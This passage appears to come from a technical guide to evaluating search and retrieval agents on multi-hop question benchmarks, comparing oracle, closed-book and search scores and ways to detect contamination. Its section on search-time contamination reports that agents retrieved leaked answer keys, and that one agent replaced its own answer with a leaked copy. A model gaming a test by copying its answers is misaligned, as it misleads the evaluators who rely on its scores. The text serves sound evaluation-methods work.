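| Gemini 1.5 Pro with a solved example | 93.0% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller model made for grading | 87.8% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | 87.0% | No |
| TRUE-NLI, a model that checks whether the text implies the answer | 82.6% | Yes |
| Searching the text for the answer | 80.9% | Yes |

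Documents can be sufficient by this definition and still support a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues allowed this on purpose, because they wanted a check that works when nobody knows the correct answer. In an oracle run, the tester knows the correct answer and should add a second check, in which a person or a strong model answers from the documents alone and the tester compares the result with the marked answer. If someone had edited the awards page to name Beavan as the winner, the page would pass the sufficiency check but fail this one.

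### What models do when the documents are insufficient

Joren and colleagues applied their check to 500 MuSiQue questions, each with its usual 20 paragraphs. Gemini judged the paragraphs insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, which is surprisingly high for a set that comes with its own evidence. In the earlier check of MuSiQue, a model judged only 81.7% of hops answerable when the gold paragraph was present. If hops failed independently, about 45% of three-hop questions would have at least one unanswerable hop ($1 - 0.817^3$), which roughly agrees with Gemini's result.

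Models did much better when the documents were sufficient, but they also answered many of the other questions correctly:

| Model | Correct, sufficient documents | Correct, insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.4% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 61.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23.3% | 10.1% |

From these figures, Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall accuracy is about 64.6% (0.446 × 83.4 + 0.554 × 49.5), so its reading loss is 35.4 points. About 28 of those points come from questions with insufficient documents and about 7 from questions with sufficient ones. The 28 points may include some real reading failures, because the check sometimes labels documents insufficient when the question is merely hard. One example is the question of how many cyclists have won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in the same year, which requires comparing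 several lists.

Memory explains many, but not all, of the correct answers that models gave with insufficient documents. Joren and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer closed-book, and the models still got some of the remaining ones right. Some of these were yes/no questions, which a model can guess. For others, the documents supplied one fact and the model remembered another. For example, one question asks which role an actress in *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The documents list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to remember the role.

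When the documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question, models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. On these cases in the hand-labelled set, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 9.6% correctly, declined 50.0% and got 40.4% wrong, while GPT-4o got only 15.4% wrong. Supplying documents also seemed to make models more willing to answer. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents but only 52% with them. A confident wrong answer in the oracle condition therefore doesn't show that the documents contained the right answer.

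Classifying documents as either sufficient or insufficient can be too crude for multi-hop questions, because the documents may support one hop but not the next. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a newer test set that grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer.

### FanOutQA: when the evidence does not fit

FanOutQA came out in early 2024, several months before FRAMES. It also tests models closed-book, with search (which Zhu and colleagues call "open-book") and with the right documents supplied ("evidence-provided"). Students wrote its 1,034 questions, each of which draws on at least five Wikipedia articles. For one question, the model must name the four Ivy League universities with the smallest endowments and give the number of Nobel laureates each has.

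Zhu and colleagues tested seven models. One of them, Mistral 7B, got stuck in loops when it tried to search. The other six had these scores, with GPT-4 as the grader:

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Closed-book | Search | Evidence provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | about 4,000 | 12.0% | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4 | about 8,000 | 14.9% | 16.4% | 30.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 16,000 | 14.5% | 7.6% | 24.3% |
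| Mixtral 8x7B | about 33,000 | 18.6% | 14.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | 19.9% | 26.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 11.0% | 21.8% | 47.0% |

The evidence for a question averages 172,000 tokens, which would fit only in Claude 2.1's context window. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the articles into short pieces, ranked them by how well they matched the question, and supplied as many as would fit. For most of the models, this involved a search and left out much of the evidence, so it was not a true oracle condition.

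In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues limited every model to 4,096 tokens. Claude 2.1's score with evidence provided fell from 47.0% to 18.9%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 41.3% to 25.0%. The models were the same, so most of the increase in reading loss probably came from the missing text.

Three of the six models did worse with search than from memory. Four did worse on a looser measure that gives credit for each part of the answer. Zhu and colleagues found that long search results pushed the question out of the context window, so the models summarized the last passage instead of answering. Repeating the question after each search did not help significantly, because this pushed out other information.

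### MoNaCo: questions that need dozens of pages

Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) wanted MoNaCo to contain questions that people might really ask, so they had crowd workers imagine what someone such as a history professor or an amateur chef would want to know. Each of the 1,315 questions requires a median of 12 Wikipedia pages to answer and an average of 43.3. One of them, which requires 719 pages, is whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely than right-wing ones to have women as leaders.

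For MoNaCo, workers split each question into smaller ones, about 90,000 in all, and answered them. A program then combined their answers. About 68% of the evidence is in tables, so a model's results with the right documents supplied depend heavily on how well the tables are converted to text.

Wolfson and colleagues tested 15 models closed-book but ran only GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B in all three conditions. Many of the answers are lists, so they used a version of F1 that compares the items in the model's answer with those in the correct one. GPT-4.1 did the matching. The last three rows of this table treat F1 as accuracy and use the unrounded scores:

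| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Search (BM25) | 37.3 | 35.1 |
| Oracle | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Search gain | −11.7 | −12.6 |
| Retrieval loss | 21.4 | 23.8 |
| Reading loss | 41.3 | 41.2 |

Supplying the gold evidence raised the scores by only about 10 points, to 58.7 for GPT-4o and 58.8 for Llama. Both models still missed many items, with recall of about 56% and precision of about 67%.

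Wolfson and colleagues raised GPT-4o's closed-book score to 55.1 by adding 21 solved examples to the prompt, with every reasoning step written out. That gain was more than half as large as the gain from supplying the gold evidence. They did not report an oracle run with these examples, so the oracle score without them may understate what GPT-4o can do with the gold evidence.

Some of the 10 points may also come from answers changing over time. About half of the answers can change, either every year or every few years. The gold evidence gives the answer from when the workers wrote it down, but a model answering from memory may give an older or newer one and be marked wrong.

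The search condition ran BM25 once per question and supplied the 20 best matches from about 80 million paragraphs, tables and lists. The evidence for a question was spread over 43 pages on average, so 20 documents often could not cover it all. This explains why search helped little, but not why scores fell below closed-book even though the prompt told the models to ignore irrelevant documents. GPT-4o's recall fell from 47.0% closed-book to 34.9% with search, so it may have limited its lists to items the documents mentioned and left out others it knew.

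Three newer models scored higher from memory than GPT-4o and Llama did with the gold evidence: o3 (61.2), GPT-5 (60.1) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (59.1). Wolfson and colleagues did not give these models the evidence, so the results don't show how much it would have helped them.

### Separating reading from combining

The reading loss does not show whether a model missed a fact in the documents or found it and combined it incorrectly. Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026), in *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, separated these problems by giving a model different amounts of help with ten technical support questions about a Hitachi software product. In one version, they gave the model the relevant facts from the manuals. In another, they gave it the conclusions that follow from those facts, so it only had to write the answer.

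GPT-4o's success rate rose above 90% when it was given the conclusions rather than only the facts, so it had more trouble drawing the conclusions than writing them up. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the method works for any set of multi-hop questions. For the DiCaprio question, a tester could first supply only the gold documents, then add a line saying that the earlier ceremony was the 72nd. If the model answers correctly only after the line is added, it can read the awards page but had trouble finding or calculating the right ceremony.

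### Ruling out answers from memory

A correct answer with the right documents supplied doesn't prove that the model used them. If it can name the winner of the costume prize in 2000 from memory, it can answer the DiCaprio question without reading the awards page. Leaving out questions that the model gets right closed-book helps, but it may still be able to answer one of the hops from memory.

One remedy is to replace the real names with invented ones, as ImplicitHop does. The tester has to change every form of a name in the question and the documents, including nicknames and surnames used alone. Related names have to change too. If the text still mentions *The Revenant*, the model can identify the ceremony from memory, even if DiCaprio has a new name.

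Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, used language models to create the records of an imaginary software company with 530 employees and 30 products. Their questions ask, for example, for the employee numbers of everyone who reviewed a certain document, which no model could have memorized. When models got all the files on the relevant product, the best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 76.55 out of 100, while the best search agent averaged 32.96. These scores may come from different models, so the gap does not necessarily show how much one model loses by having to search. The supplied files also include irrelevant ones, which makes this test harder than one that supplies only the documents needed to answer.

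The other remedy is to keep the real names and alter a fact. For example, a tester could replace Lindy Hemming's name on the awards page with an invented one, everywhere it appears, and tell the model to answer from the documents. The model has read the page if it gives the invented name, and has used its memory if it answers "Lindy Hemming".

Altering the first fact tests whether the model follows the whole chain. If the documents say that DiCaprio won in 2015, the earlier ceremony becomes the one in 1999, where Sandy Powell won the costume prize. The tester also has to supply the page on the 1999 ceremony. A model that ignores the alteration and miscounts by a year would also answer "Sandy Powell", so a larger change of date would be better.

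A model that gives the true answer despite an altered passage may still have read the passage correctly and rejected it for contradicting its training. The tester should therefore read the written reasoning and keep a separate count of answers that mention both versions. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* used altered passages to test whether small models would decline to answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports that telling these models to decline worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

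### Is oracle accuracy an upper bound?

Results on the full question sets support Krishna and colleagues' use of the oracle score as an upper bound, at least as a rule of thumb. In FRAMES, FanOutQA and MoNaCo, every model tested with both gold documents and search scored higher with the gold documents.

But the gold documents are only one possible set, and another may suit the model better. Let $a_i(D)$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly with documents $D$, and let $G_i$ be the gold documents for that question. Then, over $n$ questions,

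$$\text{oracle accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(G_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_D a_i(D)$$

The right-hand side is the score the model would get with the best possible documents for every question. Oracle accuracy can't be higher than this score but can be lower, so a search system can beat oracle accuracy. A search might find a page that states the final answer directly and saves the model a hop, or a short page that is easier to read than a long gold article.

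The FRAMES results on numerical questions and on articles supplied on request suggest that the instructions and the way the model receives the documents also matter.

The oracle score, measured with the gold documents supplied, is most useful as a ceiling on the search score when those documents are sufficient and fit in the context window, and when both tests use the same instructions and tools. A tester should still list the questions that the model gets right with search but wrong with the gold documents. If this happens repeatedly for the same question, the tester should check its gold documents first.

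## Testing with search: live web or fixed collection

The main choice in a search run is whether to use the live web or a fixed collection. Testing on the live web comes closest to what users will get. But pages change and disappear, and search companies do not publish how they rank results, so the same model may score differently a month later.

A fixed collection stays the same. The tester can replace one part of the system, such as the search engine, and keep everything else as it was. If the collection has marked gold documents, the tester can also count how many of them the model's searches returned:

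$$\text{recall}_i=\frac{|R_i\cap G_i|}{|G_i|}$$

Here $G_i$ is the set of gold documents for question $i$, and $R_i$ is the set of documents that the model's searches returned. For the DiCaprio question, a model that finds the page on the 88th awards but not the one on the 72nd has a recall of 50%. An average recall of 50% can mean that the model found one of two pages for every question, or both pages for half of the questions. It could answer far more questions in the second case, so the tester should also report how often the model found every gold document.

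On the live web this count means little, because dozens of unmarked pages may name the same Oscar winner. A fixed collection is better for finding out what limits a model. A smaller run on the live web can then test whether the result also holds there.

### Building BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025 to test agents on facts that are hard to find on the web. One question asks for the title of a publication, dated before June 2023, that covers cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another has a PhD. Each clue fits a huge number of pages, so it is hard to know where to start, but a grader can check the answer quickly.

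BrowseComp came with answers but no documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a fixed collection for it in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and had it search the web for pages that supported each clue. o3 failed to supply evidence for 124 questions, and for another 137 they could not download at least one of the pages.

Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed. The rejected ones included 42 that needed distances from Google Maps and 13 with unclear or multiple answers.

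The students used two labels, "evidence" and "gold". Evidence documents support any of the clues, and there are about 6.1 per question. They correspond to the gold documents in FRAMES or HotpotQA. Chen and colleagues use "gold" only for documents that contain the final answer, about 2.9 per question. The answer can be implicit. For example, if the question asks how many papers someone has published, a page that lists all seven is a gold document even if it doesn't state the total.

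GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the Google results for these queries were downloaded as distractors. A distractor usually matches one part of the question, so it can easily mislead an agent that checks only one clue. The final collection has 100,195 documents.

### Changing only the retriever

Chen and colleagues gave each model a search tool that returned the first 512 tokens of the five best-matching documents. They ran every model with BM25, the keyword method, and again with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever. They also ran the models closed-book. All the models date from 2025.

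| Model | Closed-book | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Search-R1 32B | 0.5% | 3.9% | 10.4% |

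Changing only the retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14.2 points and more than doubled the scores of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. With the better retriever, GPT-5 found 79.0% of the evidence documents instead of 61.7%, although it searched slightly less often (21.7 times per question instead of 23.2).

GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it searched the live web through Google, which is between its scores with BM25 and the dense retriever on the fixed collection. But Google was searching a vastly larger set of pages, and the live score combines the effect of those extra pages with the effect of Google's ranking. We therefore can't tell from it how Google's ranking compares with the other two.

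The closed-book scores of o3 and GPT-5 are suspiciously high for questions whose answers are meant to be hard to find. Chen and colleagues suggest that both models may have been trained on BrowseComp. They also warn that the collection may favour pages that o3 finds easily, since o3 proposed many of them.

#### Is the collection large enough?

Because a collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web, Chen and colleagues added pages from a public web collection, bringing the total to about 9.8 million. Search-R1's score with the dense retriever fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Its score with BM25 rose from 3.9% to 4.7%, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is.

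*CORE* (2026) describes a newer fixed-collection test that moves BrowseComp-Plus questions to an independently built collection of 553 million documents and keeps only the questions for which the collection contains support for every hop. Another newer test has 232 questions and a copy of Wikipedia from November 2023.

### The oracle result

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly. This makes it possible to compute all three gaps for one model:

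| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Search gain | 10.7 | 31.6 |
| Retrieval loss | 78.9 | 58.1 |
| Reading loss | 6.5 | 6.5 |

People reviewed every question that GPT-4.1 got wrong in the oracle condition and confirmed that the documents were sufficient, so the 6.5 points are failures of reading or reasoning. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on FRAMES with repeated search, the reading loss was much larger than the retrieval loss. Differences between the questions probably explain most of this reversal. BrowseComp questions are hard because many people or publications could fit each clue. The evidence documents are already about the right one, so a model given them doesn't have to find it.

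The retriever accounts for only part of the 58.1-point retrieval loss. GPT-5 reached 70.1% with the same retriever, partly because it searched two and a half times as often as GPT-4.1. The 512-token limit also hid parts of pages. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two per question.

### Why one search misses the second hop

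A query made from the whole question lacks the bridge entity. It also combines all the clues, so it tends to return pages that loosely match several of them instead of the page that resolves one.

BrowseComp-Plus shows how much evidence a single search can miss. With the whole question as the query, BM25 found only 4.7% of the evidence documents in its top 100 results. GPT-5 also used BM25 on the same collection, and found 61.7% of them with 23 searches per question, which returned at most about 116 documents in total. Since the number of documents was similar, the difference came from GPT-5 writing its own queries and using what it read to write the next ones.

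A better retriever also helps with a single search, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B still found only 14.5% of the evidence in its top five results and 47.7% in its top 100.

### Search-R1 and the older question sets

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to search. A model tries a task many times, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model reasons in writing and, when it lacks a fact, puts a query between two markers. A program runs the search and inserts the results, and the model continues until it gives an answer or runs out of actions. It gets a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the correct one. The training calculation leaves out the retrieved text, so the model learns only from the text it wrote.

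Later papers have largely kept the same test. *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (2026) describes it as a dense retriever searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with answers scored by exact match. *HindSearch* (2026) trains on about 169,000 questions from HotpotQA and the single-hop set Natural Questions. Its scores on 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle therefore show how well the training carries over to datasets it did not include, while its HotpotQA score does not.

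*APEX-Searcher* (2026) lists these exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 18.3% | 25.0% | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Written reasoning, no search | 9.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% | 23.2% |
| One retrieval | 29.9% | 23.5% | 5.8% | 20.8% |
| Repeated search by prompting (IRCoT) | 13.3% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 22.4% |
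| Repeated search by prompting (Search-o1) | 18.7% | 17.6% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| Repeated search after training (Search-R1) | 37.0% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 36.8% |

Searching once helped most on HotpotQA, where many questions need only one paragraph. It added less than 3 points on MuSiQue, which filtered out many such questions, and did worse than no search at all on 2WikiMultihopQA. Prompting the model to search repeatedly was no better than searching once on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, so a small model may need training before extra searches help.

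The written-reasoning scores may be too low, because exact match may have rejected correct answers with extra words around them. Oddly, reasoning halved the score on HotpotQA, and the 3-billion-parameter version of the model scored 0% on Bamboogle in the same condition.

#### Separating search from training

Search-R1's lead over the direct answer is not its search gain, because training changed the model as well. Jin and colleagues included a useful control, a model trained on the same questions without a search engine. *IG-Search* (2026) lists scores for the 3-billion-parameter version:

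| Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 14.9% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Trained without search | 20.8% | 27.5% | 6.0% | 19.2% |
| Trained with search (Search-R1) | 33.1% | 31.0% | 12.4% | 23.2% |

On Bamboogle, training without search accounts for 16.8 points of the 20.8-point rise from the first row to the last. On HotpotQA, most of the rise appears only with search. To measure how much search helps a trained model, a tester should also run that model with its search tool turned off, as Chen and colleagues did.

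Scores for the same method also vary between papers. For the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 based on the instruction-following version of Qwen, *IG-Search* reports 23.2% on Bamboogle (29 correct answers) and *APEX-Searcher* reports 8.8% (11 correct answers). For the version based on the plain pretrained model, *IG-Search* reports 12.8% and *R²-Searcher* (2026) reports 25.6%. To compare a new method with Search-R1, it is therefore safer to rerun both than to copy a published score.

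Stronger base models have raised the scores, but searching several times still beats searching once. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) gives two scores per test for Qwen3-8B. On MuSiQue, the model scored 7–8% with one retrieval and 22–23% with Search-R1. On Bamboogle, it scored 26–31% with one retrieval and 53–54% with Search-R1. None of these tables includes a score for the model when given the right documents, so they don't show how much of the remaining loss comes from retrieval.

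Success on these sets does not carry over to harder searches. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 32-billion-parameter Search-R1, which was trained to search, made fewer than two searches per question. With the dense retriever, it did no better than Qwen3-32B, which had no such training. In *CAFE* (2026), search training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to only 7.7%.

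### Settings to fix before a search run

The tester should settle the following points in advance and publish them with the score.

**The search tool** includes the retriever, the number of results it returns, and anything that reorders them. When Chen and colleagues had a second model reorder the top 20 results and showed GPT-4.1 the best five, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 47.1%. Some agents use no retriever. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes one that searches the BrowseComp-Plus files with terminal commands.

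Giving the model short extracts instead of full pages saves money but can cut off the answer. With 512-token extracts, the answer was still visible in at least one document for 86.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions. For the other 13.5%, a search could return the right page without showing the answer.

**The number of searches.** More searches usually help, but they also use more resources. With the dense retriever, gpt-oss-20B scored 13.4% at its low reasoning setting, using about 2 searches per question, and 34.6% at its high setting, using about 24. The high setting also allows more reasoning between searches, so the gain can't be attributed to searching alone. A fair comparison should set the same search limit for every model and report the average number each one used.

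Search results can fill the model's context window. Five extracts of 512 tokens add 2,560 tokens per search, or nearly 60,000 over 23 searches. Five whole documents of about 5,200 words each would add about 26,000 words per search. The tester has to decide what the software does when the window is full. It could drop the oldest results, summarize them, or make the model answer, but it should never drop the question, which happened in FanOutQA.

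Search-R1 stops when it answers or reaches its action limit. The log should record which of the two ended each run, because a model that stops too early needs a different fix from one that runs out of searches. Technical failures should be logged separately. In one test of a Perplexity agent, 121 of 2,500 runs failed even after repeated attempts. If an agent answered 40% of the other questions correctly, counting that many failures as wrong answers would lower its score to about 38%, and that drop would look like retrieval loss.

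The log should contain every query in order, the addresses and ranks of the results, the exact text the model received, and any reasoning it wrote. On the live web, the tester should also record the date and save a copy of each page, since the page may change before someone checks the answer.

### SealQA: conflicting and unhelpful results

BrowseComp-Plus tests whether an agent can find rare pages. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses questions for which Google returns plenty of pages, but many are wrong or useless. The researchers wrote 254 such questions over eight months. About 72% involve what they call advanced reasoning, which includes multi-hop questions, counting and reading charts. They labelled a question "conflicting" if the results mix correct and misleading answers, and "unhelpful" if no result has the correct answer.

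| Model | Unhelpful, no search | Unhelpful, with search | Conflicting, no search | Conflicting, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5% | 18.2% | 15.3% | 22.2% |
| o3 | – | 30.0% | – | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 9.1% | 23.6% | 12.5% |

Pham and colleagues conclude that unhelpful search results hurt accuracy more than conflicting ones, though the evidence is weak. With search, the models scored 3 to 5 points lower on questions with unhelpful results than on questions with conflicting results, but DeepSeek-R1 already had a similar gap without search.

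Adding Google results to the prompt more clearly hurt DeepSeek-R1. Its overall accuracy halved from 22.4% to 11.0%, though another comparison in the same paper shows a smaller drop, from 19.3% to 15.4%. The losses were on older facts. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on those whose answers change quickly. The model seems to have replaced correct answers from its training with wrong ones from bad pages.

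Whether search helps can depend on how the model searches. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0% without search, 14.6% with Google results pasted into its prompt, and 20.5% with ChatGPT's own search tool.

When Pham and colleagues supplied only the correct document, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0%. Its search gain is therefore 5.5 points, its retrieval loss 27.5 and its reading loss 52.0. Five researchers each tried 50 of the questions, with one correct page and four misleading ones for each question. They averaged 50.4%, so some of the reading loss probably comes from questions that are hard for people too.

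Returning more results per search can lower accuracy. With the correct document placed first, GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% of questions correctly when 12 distractors followed it, but 3.9% when 30 did. The newer GPT-4.1 mini fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%.

GPT-5 did much better than the earlier models, scoring 63.8% on the full set with search and 37.8% without. But Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions, and they warn that it may have found the dataset online.

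### When an agent finds the answer list

This problem is called search-time contamination. It happens when the model, while searching, finds a page that contains the test question and its answer, even if it did not see the answer in training.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three Perplexity search agents, tested on sets of general-knowledge and expert questions, retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and for about 1% of those in SimpleQA. In one case, an agent compared its own answer with the one in the leaked copy and chose the leaked one.

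They then blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Both runs used the same questions, so the drop can't be explained by the affected questions being easier. If the 15% means percentage points, accuracy on all of Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only about half a point.

That is probably an underestimate, because the check searched only for dataset names in Hugging Face addresses and would have missed a copy on a blog or in a paper. When Han and colleagues restricted the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Some of the excluded pages may have been legitimate sources, though, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

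Medical exam questions have been copied much more widely. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, the agent with the highest FRAMES score listed earlier, on six medical question sets. On MedMCQA, an older set of entrance-exam questions, the agent found leaked answers for about 24% of the questions. Its tentative answers were correct 19% of the time just before it found a leak and 79% on the next turn.

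Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. This is weaker evidence than the blocking test because they compared questions with and without signs of a leak, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. A high leak rate doesn't necessarily raise scores much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 exam questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

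Neither study reports a comparable estimate for FRAMES or HotpotQA. However, a leaked answer would distort the comparison between the three conditions because it raises only the search score, making the search gain too large and the retrieval loss too small.

#### Blocking sites or withholding questions

Blocking sites that host datasets works with existing public questions, and other testers can repeat it. For most multi-hop factual questions, it removes little useful information, because facts such as who won an Oscar appear on many other sites. But no list of sites is complete. Dataset makers often add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the dataset out of training data. Han and colleagues found copies from which someone had removed the string, and filtering for it misses those copies. Requiring a login also stops protecting the questions once a user uploads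 them elsewhere.

Researchers who use a blocklist therefore also need to check the logs afterwards. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can build their own tools for labelling data, combines a long blocklist with a model that audits all 60 runs for leaked labels. The audit has to cover what the pages contained, not just their addresses. In the medical tests, Tongyi DeepResearch did worse on two of the six sets when its results included suspicious addresses, because many of those pages did not give it the answer. A language model that read the pages was better at finding leaks. On one set, it caught 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified, with no false alarms.

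Withholding the questions is the stronger protection, because there is no answer list to find, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. The questions also become less secret with use, since an agent on the live web sends parts of each one to a search company, and Han and colleagues warn that published logs can leak the rest. A LessWrong post, *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, discusses an Anthropic finding that agents can leave traces of their searches on the web, where later agents may find them.

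A fixed collection avoids most of this if the tester first searches it for the wording of the questions and removes any copies. The tester can also delete the gold documents and see which questions the model still answers correctly. But a fixed collection doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so the closed-book run is still necessary.

The safest plan for the live web is to write new questions, keep them private until the test is over, and still block known dataset sites and audit the logs. If a leak turns up, the tester can block the page and rerun the question. Dropping the question is also fair if the tester drops it from all three conditions.

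## Checking whether search found the answer or confirmed a memory

A model with search can score high even if it found few of the answers by searching. On the DiCaprio question, it may already guess from memory that Lindy Hemming won the costume prize. It can then search for her name, open a page that confirms the award, and answer correctly without finding out when DiCaprio won or counting back sixteen years.

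Using search to confirm a guess from memory is fine for someone who only wants the answer. But it requires a good guess, so it fails on facts the model has never seen, such as last week's news or a company's internal records. To measure how well a model will do on such facts, a tester has to separate the answers the model found by searching from those it only confirmed.

Search gain doesn't fully separate finding an answer from confirming a remembered one. Suppose a model remembers four designers who might have won. Without search, it picks one at random and is right 25% of the time. With search, it can look up all four and always be right. Its search gain is 75 points, although search only helped it choose between names it already had.

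### Asking several times without tools

The first check is to ask each question several times without tools and see whether the right answer ever comes up. Pass@4, which counts a question as correct if any of four attempts is right, suits this check but is a misleading baseline for search gain. The model may need only one correct guess, which it can then confirm by searching.

*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) ran this check on six models and four question sets, including BrowseComp. Pass@4 on BrowseComp ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. Average pass@4 across all 24 combinations of model and question set was 38.9%.

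With tools, MiniMax gained 28.5 points to reach 73.0%, and DeepSeek gained 49.4 points to reach 69.8%. Their scores are close with search, but MiniMax answered more than twice as many questions correctly without it.

Part of that difference may come from the reasoning settings. Fan and colleagues turned DeepSeek's reasoning off for the closed-book run, while the Kimi and GLM models could reason at length before answering. The 20.4% score may therefore underestimate how much DeepSeek could answer from memory.

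### Removing the evidence from the search index

The second check leaves the search tool in place but removes the documents that support the answer. Fan and colleagues did this with BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed collection with marked evidence for BrowseComp questions. They deleted every document marked as supporting a clue or containing the answer, and kept the distractors. If search only adds information, a model should do about as well as it does closed-book. All six did much worse:

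| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | Pass@4 with evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and lose direction when they find no confirmation. They argue that a good search agent would keep a plausible answer when its searches find nothing useful.

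But giving up the answer may be reasonable, because the model doesn't know that someone has removed the evidence. Suppose it is 40% sure of a name. If the name is right, a search should find support for it 90% of the time, and if the name is wrong, a search never will. After a search that finds no support, the probability that the name is right falls to

$$\frac{0.4\times0.1}{0.4\times0.1+0.6\times1}\approx 6\%$$

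A model that drops the name is then drawing the correct conclusion from the search results, because it has good reason to trust the search engine. The remaining distractors also make other names look more plausible.

The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed both prompts would answer more questions closed-book, and a declined answer counts as wrong. The drop from 26.1% to 6.2% therefore combines the effects of reasonable doubt, misleading documents and different instructions.

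A tester can make the comparison fairer by using the same instructions in both runs and asking the model at the end for its best guess and whether it found support for it. A model that gives the right name and reports finding no support has handled the missing evidence well. Tao and colleagues' control, removing a similar amount of unrelated text, also makes the comparison fairer.

Combined with the closed-book and ordinary search runs, evidence removal suggests where a correct answer came from:

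| Closed-book | Ordinary search | Evidence removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | wrong | Search supplied something the model lacked |
| right | right | right | The model knew the answer and kept it |
| right | right | wrong | The model knew the answer but dropped it without confirmation |
| wrong | right | right | The remaining documents still support the answer, or the model guessed |

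The first row can also include answers that the model half remembered, like the four designers above.

### Tracing where each query came from

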